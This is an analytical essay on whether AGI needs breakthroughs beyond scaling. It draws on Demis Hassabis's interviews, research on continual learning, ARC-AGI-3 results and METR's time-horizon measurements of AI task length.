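Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. DeepSeek likewise credits the base model with much of R1-Zero's potential, and says that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

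Others have found that reinforcement learning can do more. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, an experiment in which a small model, trained for 16,000 hours of chip time, learned strategies beyond those of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training on a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. AlphaZero started from random moves, so reinforcement learning can create skill where there was none, at least in a game with exact rules and unlimited practice.

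The distinction also becomes less important as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% a step, it will complete the task more than a third of the time. In practice, training has given the model a new ability, even though it could already do every step.

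Yue and colleagues found that distillation reliably added abilities, but it can't take the leading laboratory beyond its own best model. If reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities a model gained in pretraining, progress at the frontier depends on better pretraining or on a method that explores more widely.

### Better models with less training compute

Reasoning models arrived at about the time that AI progress accelerated. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. OpenAI previewed o1 five months later, so either the estimated date is slightly early or something else contributed.

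OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 give a more direct comparison. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, relied mainly on a very large increase in pretraining. GPT-5 followed in August and was more capable, yet Epoch AI thinks it probably took less compute to train. It attributes this to reinforcement learning still needing little compute compared with pretraining, so OpenAI could improve a smaller base model by scaling up that stage, using less compute than training another very large model would take. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, because reinforcement learning would soon need a lot of compute too.

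This is good evidence that a larger pretraining run was not the best way to get a better model in 2025, but it doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. The estimates cover only training, and GPT-5 can use far more compute than GPT-4.5 on a difficult question because it reasons before answering.

### A new quantity to scale

Reasoning models hardly qualify as a breakthrough if a breakthrough has to be a new idea. They are still transformers, researchers had been asking language models to reason step by step since 2022, and reinforcement learning is much older. Hassabis told Y Combinator that today's thinking modes were aspects of the AlphaGo work "coming back now", and that his laboratory was revisiting other ideas from that time, including AlphaGo's tree search.

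If a breakthrough is instead a change that lets developers do what they couldn't do before, the case for calling reasoning models a breakthrough is much stronger. R1-Zero's mathematics score rose fivefold with a few per cent more compute. The change also gave laboratories two new things to scale, reinforcement learning and the length of the model's reasoning, and they scaled both. The step to reasoning models is most accurately described as a new combination of old ideas that made new kinds of scaling worthwhile.

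People who think scale is enough can point out that the method needed a strong base model, works better with a larger one, and has fairly predictable returns to compute. In their view, labs will keep finding changes of this size as they scale, so AGI may not require anything more radical. People who expect to need breakthroughs can reply that spending more on the existing recipe gave OpenAI GPT-4.5, and that someone had to work out what else to scale. Since reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns, someone may have to find another thing to scale.

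The reply seems right about the past, and it counts against the strictest version of the scaling view, that developers need only enlarge what they already have. But the change it describes was much less radical than the transformer. If Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs could be of this kind, his claim is compatible with a fairly optimistic view of scaling. He called Deep Think only "maybe part of one", though, which suggests he had something larger in mind.

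## What does Hassabis think is missing, and how has his view changed?

In interviews between December 2025 and May 2026, Hassabis gave a longer list of what AI still lacks than he had on stage with Brin. The list includes learning after release, memory that selects what to keep, long-term planning, accurate world models, consistency and invention. He told Y Combinator in April 2026 that he was "pretty sure" large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning would be part of the final design, so his list is of things to add to current models. The list changed little over the following months, but he came to expect AGI much sooner.

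### Learning after release

A language model's parameters normally stay the same after release, so it doesn't retain what it learns in a conversation unless other software saves the text and feeds it back in. With continual learning, experience would change the model itself. Hassabis told Kantrowitz at Davos in January 2026 that the "general" in AGI means general learning, so by his definition a system that has stopped learning can hardly qualify.

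Training a model on new material after release can damage what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis said on the 20VC podcast in April that nobody had quite worked out how to add new learning to a system that took months to train, according to the transcript on Versolexis.

He thinks the brain shows that it can be done. For his doctorate in neuroscience, he studied the hippocampus, a brain region essential for remembering events. During sleep, the brain replays important episodes from the day and integrates some of their content into its existing knowledge. DeepMind borrowed the idea of replay for DQN, its 2013 program for playing Atari video games. DQN stored its recent moves and their results, then trained on samples of them, a technique called experience replay. If it had trained only on its latest moves, it would have seen long runs of nearly identical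 screens and could have lost what it had learned about other situations.

Replay would take a lot of compute for a personal assistant with many users. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters learns from a million tokens of one user's conversations, and the developer mixes in nine old tokens for every new one to prevent forgetting. Training on these 10 million tokens would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is very little. Doing it for a billion users would take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twelve times the compute used to train Grok 4, and each user would need a separate version of the model. People can learn a fact from hearing it once, so the brain must have a more efficient method.

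In January, Google released Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Hassabis called it "baby steps" and wanted something deeper than giving the model the data each time.

### Memory that keeps what matters

The context window is the amount of text, images and other input that a model can process at once. Hassabis compares it to human working memory, which holds about seven digits, whereas a model's window can hold a million tokens or more. He calls developers' use of these long windows "brute force" because they put everything in, including unimportant or wrong information.

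Hassabis told Y Combinator that even a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, video of a month of someone's waking hours would take about 1.4 billion tokens. He added that even with a perfect record, it would take work to find whatever matters for the decision at hand. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The month of video would need about two million times as many comparisons as the 20 minutes.

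Hassabis would like a system to store only what is important, as he says the brain does. The hard part is deciding what is important before knowing what the user will ask. For example, a remark about a friend's allergy may seem trivial until the user plans a dinner for that friend.

### Planning and world models

Hassabis said in January that AI systems could plan over short periods but not over long ones. His example of long-term planning is a student who spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. On 20VC he also mentioned hierarchical planning, which means settling the main stages of a plan before the details.

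Planning in stages can save a lot of work. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. If a planner first chooses among ten options for each of four stages, then works out the five steps within each stage separately, it considers only 410,000 combinations. This works only if the stages are fairly independent and the planner can judge a stage before knowing its details.

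To compare plans, a system also needs a world model to predict what each plan would lead to. Hassabis regards video generators such as Google's Veo as a step towards one, because a system that can generate a realistic scene must have captured something about how liquids and objects behave. He acknowledged that the physics is not completely accurate and that the results only have to look right to the human eye. A robot pouring a drink needs more accurate physics, because it has to predict correctly where the liquid will land.

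Hassabis's own research suggests that memory and planning may be connected. The business professor Jennifer Aaker describes his doctoral work in the transcript of a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). Patients with damage to the hippocampus had lost the ability to imagine rich new scenes as well as to recall the past. If machines work in a similar way, better memory might also help them plan, though findings about patients are weak evidence about how to design software.

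### Consistency

On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Hassabis discussed why AI systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad yet make mistakes in school mathematics. He also said they still couldn't play a decent game of chess. He calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence" and said on 20VC that consistency might be one of the biggest remaining problems.

It may also be the one that least needs a single breakthrough. According to the podcast transcript in StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), Hassabis thought different failures had different causes. For instance, a model may miscount the letters in a word because it receives tokens and may not have access to the individual letters. He said developers could fix each cause and then see what was left. If similar mistakes kept appearing in new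 places, that would suggest a deeper problem.

Another part of consistency is knowing when not to answer. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score for its predictions. A language model's probabilities for the next token don't show how likely the whole statement is to be true. They may be low because they are split among several ways of wording the same fact, or high for the next word in a false sentence. Hassabis wants models to use their thinking time to check their answers before giving them. He thought they were perhaps only halfway to doing this reliably.

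### Invention

The last item is the most demanding. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that human experts had not expected. Hassabis considers the move genuinely new, but he expects AGI to do more, such as invent a game like Go. He would ask the system for a beautiful game that people can learn in five minutes and play in an afternoon, but that takes many lifetimes to master.

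His mathematical version starts from the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In April he thought AI might be a couple of years from solving one. He considered it a level harder to propose a new set that leading mathematicians would think worth a lifetime's study. That task has no existing pattern to match, and he suspects it takes some kind of reasoning by analogy.

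Hassabis sometimes calls the relativity test he described to Fridman the "Einstein test". Developers would now stop the training text at 1901 and see whether the system arrives at what Einstein published in 1905. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes another version, with a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity as the target. Success would be impressive if no later physics had leaked into the training text. Failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1901 than developers use today, and the system might have had too little to learn from.

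Hassabis told Y Combinator that either current models lack the ability to invent or "we're not using them in the right way".

### Six gaps, but perhaps one or two ideas

Hassabis lists about six gaps but expects that at most one or two big ideas are missing. Both can be true because one idea could help close several gaps. A good method of continual learning might also provide selective memory, and an accurate world model would make planning easier. Smaller improvements might be enough for consistency. He told Y Combinator that existing techniques might achieve all of these abilities with "incremental innovation".

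Hassabis's estimate of the chance that AGI needs something new has hardly changed. In July 2025 he put it at about 50/50. On the December podcast he said he was betting that AGI would take both scaling and innovation, and he said DeepMind still divided its effort about equally between them. A month later he told Kantrowitz it was unclear whether scaling existing ideas would be enough, but if pushed he would side with those who expect to need "one or two really big, insightful innovations".

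By April he was back at even odds. He said 50/50 on 20VC while explaining his disagreement with Yann LeCun, who regards large language models as a dead end. He told Y Combinator "about 50-50" and added that he didn't think more than one or two ideas were missing. The difference between leaning one way and even odds is too small to treat as a change of mind, especially since he was answering different questions.

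In this forecast, Hassabis gives an even chance that AGI needs no new big idea and an even chance that it needs one or two, so the expected number is between a half and one. Quoting him as saying that AGI needs one or two breakthroughs leaves out the even chance that it needs none.

### From "five to ten years" to "two to three"

His timelines have changed much more. He told Axios in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). TeamDay's summary of that interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, adds that he was using a high bar for AGI. He repeated the estimate at Davos in January.

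In a conversation at Stanford in May 2026, the same week as Google I/O, Hassabis gave 2030, "plus or minus a year", as his estimate for AGI. The university published the conversation on 18 June. In July he wrote on X that AGI was probably only a few years away, according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026). The shortest estimate comes from a Wall Street Journal Magazine profile in October, which also appeared in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

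| Date | Occasion | Estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hard Fork | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | Axios interview | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Davos | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | 20VC | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| April 2026 | Y Combinator | About 2030 | About 2030 |
| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
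| July 2026 | Essay on X | A few years | Not specified |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal Magazine | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

Hassabis's January and October ranges don't overlap, and the midpoint of the October range is about four years earlier. The October figure is the interviewer's paraphrase. Hassabis's quoted words, "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", make the direction clear but give no dates. The profile says that earlier in 2026 he expected AGI in three to five years, which fits what he said at Stanford but not at Davos.

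His estimates have lengthened as well as shortened. In a January 2025 interview he said AGI was probably three to five years away, meaning 2028 to 2030, and in May he gave the longer estimate. His October 2026 forecast is close to the one from January 2025. These shifts are hard to reconcile with his statement on 20VC that his expectations had "not really" changed since the founders' 20-year forecast of 2010.

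At Stanford, Hassabis said he thought AGI was close mainly because AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, had become useful that year. Several developments he had expected to come later were also coming together. He had just told the I/O audience that people would look back on this time as the "foothills of the singularity", using "singularity" to mean the new era that AGI would bring. He told the Stanford audience that he had said this partly because society needed to hear it. Tom's Guide likewise reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to give his dates more weight than his phrases.

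Part of the change in his view could also come from how he defines AGI. In January his standard for AGI included physical skill at the level of elite athletes, and he said robotics was "still way off" that. On 20VC in April he defined AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and the October profile used a similar definition. If he no longer counts physical skill, AGI could come sooner by his definition even if AI progresses no faster.

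### Can the dates be right if the ideas are missing?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected to the new timeline soon after the Stanford conversation. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared the forecast of about 2030 with the one from Davos, where Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" the creativity of a great scientist or artist. Marcus shares the strict definition of AGI Hassabis gave in January and thinks, for the reasons Hassabis gave then, that AGI won't arrive this decade.

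The problems on Hassabis's list still look unsolved, which is a more serious objection than his changing his mind in four months. In late May, *2030年AGI倒數計時？*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, reported that he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year, but thought physical understanding, long-term planning and memory still needed real breakthroughs. Some of these problems are old; researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s.

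Asking about each gap separately makes a short timeline look less likely. If each of six gaps has an independent 80% chance of closing within three years, the chance that all six will close is only 26%. But if each idea needed has an independent 80% chance of being found in that time, the chance of closing all six is 80% if they need only one idea and 64% if they need two. Nobody knows how closely the gaps are connected, so it is unclear how strong this objection is.

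Hassabis's even odds that AGI needs a breakthrough are also compatible with a short timeline. Suppose the chance of AGI within three years is 80% if no big idea is missing and 30% if one is. The overall chance is then 55%, so someone could hold those even odds and still expect AGI within three years. But this requires considerable confidence in existing methods. If the first figure were 50%, the overall chance would fall to 40%.

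A new idea would also take time to develop. DeepSeek published its method for building reasoning models only months after OpenAI previewed o1, but GPT-3 came three years after the transformer. If the missing idea is more like the transformer, a laboratory probably needs to have it already for AGI to arrive by 2029. Hassabis may know of unpublished results that justify his confidence, and he said in May 2025 that his teams had promising ideas. AI could also shorten the search. His successor at Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has credited part of the company's faster progress to AI systems that help develop new ones, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

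The method behind the original 20-year forecast may explain how Hassabis can hold both views. He told 20VC that he and his co-founder Shane Legg had extrapolated growth in compute and progress in algorithms. People can make this kind of forecast without knowing which problems remain or how to solve them. It includes future breakthroughs in the trend, which is reasonable if they keep arriving at about the usual rate, but it can't show in advance whether one will be unusually hard.

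The objection therefore shows that Hassabis's October estimate needs more support than he has given in public, not that he contradicts himself. Useful agents are real progress, but an agent can carry out a long task and learn nothing lasting from it, so their usefulness doesn't show which of the gaps he describes had begun to close.

### His interests

Hassabis could benefit from several possible answers. If AGI needs breakthroughs, his laboratory's strength in research would be an advantage. On 20VC he credited Google and DeepMind with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. He predicted that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain an advantage over the next few years, because the industry was wringing "all the juice" out of its last set of ideas. In January he had told Kantrowitz that existing designs and data could yield more. Google would also do well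 if scale were enough, since it has its own chips and plenty of money.

Predicting short timelines to AGI helps AI companies raise money and recruit staff. At Stanford, Hassabis said some of his peers were "way too certain" in their public statements and suggested that fundraising might be one motive. He has that motive too, because he runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to develop medicines. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). When he changed roles in August, he stopped managing Google DeepMind day to day but kept his post at Isomorphic.

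A strict definition of AGI also makes it harder for a competitor to claim to have reached it first. In January, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered AGI under-defined. Hassabis replied that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term. He also wondered why companies that claimed AGI was imminent would bother with advertising.

His scientific background may influence him as much as his commercial interests do. He studied the hippocampus, so he is well placed to notice what language models lack compared with the brain. He may also overestimate how closely a machine has to resemble the brain.

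## Are the missing abilities arriving through scale or through new ideas?

If existing methods can close the gaps on Hassabis's list, those gaps should narrow as laboratories scale the methods up. By late 2026, models had become far better at long tasks and at working out unfamiliar games. There was much less evidence that they could keep what they learned or judge which questions are worth asking. The cause of the gains is often unclear, because companies publish the scores of their newest models but seldom the compute or the methods behind them.

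### Why a larger model doesn't remember more

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a model uses the same parameters for many skills. A toy model might have only two parameters, x and y, which both start at 1. Its old skill works whenever x + y = 2, and a new skill works when x = 3. Training on the new skill alone moves x to 3 and leaves y at 1, because the new skill doesn't depend on y. The sum is now 4, so the model has lost the old skill, although x = 3 and y = −1 would have worked for both. Replay helps because it mixes in examples of the old skill, which would have pushed y down to −1.

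Developers mostly avoid the problem by leaving the parameters alone after release and relying on context windows and saved notes.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tested what models retain without such help. It scored them on ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. One was long-term memory storage, tested with questions that ask for things like the name of a person the model "met" yesterday or the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on this ability.

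*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives a finer breakdown of the same two models. Their average score for working memory, which holds information during a task, rose from 25% for GPT-4 to 44% for GPT-5, while storage stayed at zero in every category. More than two years of scaling and better methods separate the models, but we should expect storage not to improve, because a model whose parameters never change will store nothing in them, whatever its size. Scaling can't fix this without a change to the model's design or the software around it.

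How much the gap matters depends on the definition of AGI. An equally weighted average would give 90% to a system that remembers nothing but is perfect at everything else. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give it zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent, and says current models use huge context windows or outside retrieval "to fake persistence".

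"Fake" may be too harsh, since people also rely on diaries and files. Still, notes have limits that learning doesn't. They can record that a customer dislikes phone calls, but a skill such as telling a promising experiment from a poor one is much harder to write down.

Notes also use compute every time the model reads them. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much calculation as reading it. If the developer mixes in nine old tokens for each new one to prevent forgetting, learning a document once takes as much compute as reading it about 30 times. An assistant that consults the same manual every day would therefore eventually use less compute by learning it, provided that one round of training were enough for the model to retain it. Developers can reduce the compute needed for rereading by saving the model's intermediate calculations.

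### Google's designs for learning after release

Google researchers have proposed designs in which part of the model does change as it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a memory module, a small network that continues to adjust its own parameters while the rest of the model stays fixed. The module tries to predict the information that goes with each new piece of text. The larger its error, the more surprising the text was, and the more the module changes:

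S_t = η S_{t−1} − θ × (gradient of the error)

M_t = (1 − α) M_{t−1} + S_t

M is the module's parameters and S is the change to them at each step. θ sets how strongly the module responds to a surprise, and η sets how long the surprise affects later steps, so the module also stores what came just after it. α sets how much the module forgets at each step. If α stayed at 1%, about 37% of a stored change would remain after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000. In practice, the model learns to vary all three values based on its input.

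This addresses Hassabis's complaint that long context windows store everything, whether or not it matters. The researchers tested Titans on language modelling, finding one fact hidden in a very long text, forecasting, and DNA data. It did better than transformers with the same context window and about as well as transformers that could see the whole text, and it worked with more than two million tokens.

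The tests mostly measured how well the model handles long inputs, which is easier than learning something lasting from them. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the design and tested it on language, product recommendations and forecasting. The memory module reduced the information lost when the model reads a text in chunks. But updating only the module, with the rest of the model frozen, was not enough for meaningful learning. One likely reason is that the frozen network has not learned to use what the memory stores. If so, developers can't simply attach such a module to a finished model.

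*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) went further and questioned the division between a part that learns and a part that doesn't. In a transformer, attention responds afresh to every token, while the layers that hold most of the model's knowledge never change after training. The researchers compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. They propose letting parameters update at a range of speeds between these extremes. One block might update every hundred tokens, for example, and another every million. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly, while the slow one retains knowledge for longer, and the model can recover some of what the fast block loses from slower blocks.

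Their model, Hope, combines this range of memories with a component that learns how to change itself. They tested it on learning a new language, answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and learning new categories without forgetting old ones. These tasks are much closer to continual learning than finding a hidden fact. The researchers call the results promising and describe their models as proofs of concept.

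Nested Learning, from Hassabis's own company, is the kind of new idea he seems to have in mind. It doesn't yet cover everything he asks for, because the researchers worked only on the quick stage of memory formation, soon after an experience, and left out the slower replay during sleep that he cites.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

A system can also learn within a single task and forget everything afterwards. Progress on this kind of learning was extremely fast in 2026. The best test of it is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

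The score on each level is found by dividing the number of actions a human needs by the number the AI needs, then squaring the result, with a cap of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%, so trying everything until something works earns almost nothing. At launch, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, about what a player would get by using 44% more actions than the baseline on every level.

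| Model | Score on the standard test |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after ARC Prize revised its score in April | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Anthropic's Fable models | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took about six months. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto Romero considered the 7.8% score poor, because most people can solve the games, but also remarkable, because GPT-5.5 had scored about a twentieth of that three months earlier. He extended the trend and expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of the year.

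At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have slightly more than doubled in those six months. If a higher score required a proportional increase in compute, that growth could not explain such a jump. But abilities can appear suddenly when a model passes a threshold, and the scoring rule exaggerates these gains because halving the number of wasted actions can quadruple the score.

ARC Prize credits Opus 5's gain to stronger logical reasoning but does not explain how the model acquired it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic has not explained the improvement either. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring and recovering from mistakes.

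Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of puzzle games, are consistent with this. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 there than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. This looks like refined training for a particular kind of puzzle, which would be neither pure scaling nor a breakthrough. Part of the gain might not extend to other unfamiliar tasks.

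ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra's behaviour in detail but not how OpenAI trained it. With its context-management features on and reasoning at the highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

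This weakens one argument for a breakthrough, that current models need far more experience than people do. On a new game, Astra needs less than people do. However, it starts with whatever it gained from an enormous amount of training, and the measure counts only moves in the game, not the calculation between them.

### The difference that memory makes

A harness is the software that presents the game to the model and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI found that this harness caused two problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

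OpenAI ran the model in its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it. With no retraining or increase in model size, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later tested Astra both ways.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Harness with more memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
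| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, no extra reasoning | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score with OpenAI's memory features was 99.9%, at the "high" reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored without those features. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, both on the standard harness.

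On this test, Astra did better with the extra memory and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. On the standard harness, it must have used much of its reasoning to recover what it had already worked out. The runs with memory also used 49% fewer tokens across the cases that Astra solved both ways.

The model matters as well as the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings, while Astra scored nearly 100% with similar ones. The games and the exact software differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so they have seldom encountered the conditions of the standard harness.

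Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, may provide further evidence. Its developers claim that their harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but such a harness can supply tools and working methods as well as memory.

Whether such help should count depends on how general it is. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had designed for that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, which suggests that most of the intelligence came from the designers. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but not software made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's settings meet that condition, but ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

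The result suggests that good engineering around a fixed model can replace a surprising amount of the learning on Hassabis's list. But it does so only within a single game, and nothing from the game changes Astra's parameters. Over months of work, the software would have to summarise its summaries many times, and each time it could discard something that later turned out to matter. ARC-AGI-3 is too short to show how well that would work.

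### How long a task can models complete?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely used measurements of how well models complete long tasks. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model can complete it at a given success rate, usually 50%. The model itself may take much less or much more time than a person.

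In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, GPT-5's at three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5's at just over five hours. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates put the doubling time at around four months.

By spring, METR's tasks were too easy to measure Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon precisely. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts it at 16 hours or more, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above that. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When only a few are that hard, success or failure on one of them can move the estimate by hours.

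A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. METR's method assumes that each time the length of a task doubles, measured by how long it takes a person, the model's odds of success fall by the same factor. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, its odds halved with each doubling. It would then succeed 94% of the time on one-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The calculation is rough, because 16 hours is a minimum and few tests check the method's predictions at 99%. But it explains how a model can complete two days' work and still be unreliable on much shorter jobs, which is the inconsistency Hassabis complains of.

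Outside researchers have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, some of which are estimates or come from only a few attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

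The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard as those that take 30, and beyond that the difficulty rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive and the growth since 2025 look more impressive.

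### Long tasks inside the laboratories

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and, mostly, a way to check the answer automatically. Work in a company often has neither. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' own tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those taking four to eight.

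These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on METR's chart, estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons he derived from general capability scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

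Part of the gap comes from who is timed. METR times generally skilled programmers, while a company's own expert may do the same job up to ten times faster. A job that counts as one hour at OpenAI might therefore count as ten hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts this but argues that it can't explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

He also argues that progress on real work is much slower than on the benchmarks. That is true at 80% success, but not obviously at 50%. Applying the kind of curve METR uses to the midpoints of OpenAI's two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are only approximate, because there are two data points for each month and most of the horizons fall outside the range of the data.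 They suggest that agents have become much more likely to complete long tasks but still fail short ones about as often.

Success also depends on the kind of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves its models. These differences suggest gaps in the agents' training or in their information about OpenAI's systems. If task length were the main obstacle, we might expect more compute to extend every kind of work together. Continual learning would help with the missing information, just as an employee who has stayed for a year no longer needs the company's code explained.

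Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the growth in time horizons, since software can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Some of its contribution comes from the method and some from the compute it uses. Earlier comparisons within the Llama and Qwen families showed that more training compute alone also lengthens the horizon. Nobody outside the companies can say how much method and compute each contributed to the 2026 models.

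Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, but even this unusually close look did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. That report and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) both say Anthropic did so because the information could help other developers move faster. This reason is weak evidence that progress depends on more than compute, because a competitor could copy a better method or a better way to use AI in research, but would gain little from knowing that Anthropic has more chips.

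### World models in games and in the physical world

Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to world models. ARC Prize found that the model turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. Its notes used notation it had invented for these games. One recorded the turn, the player's position and direction, and the fact that the player was carrying nothing. Others listed a sequence of changes to make to particular objects.

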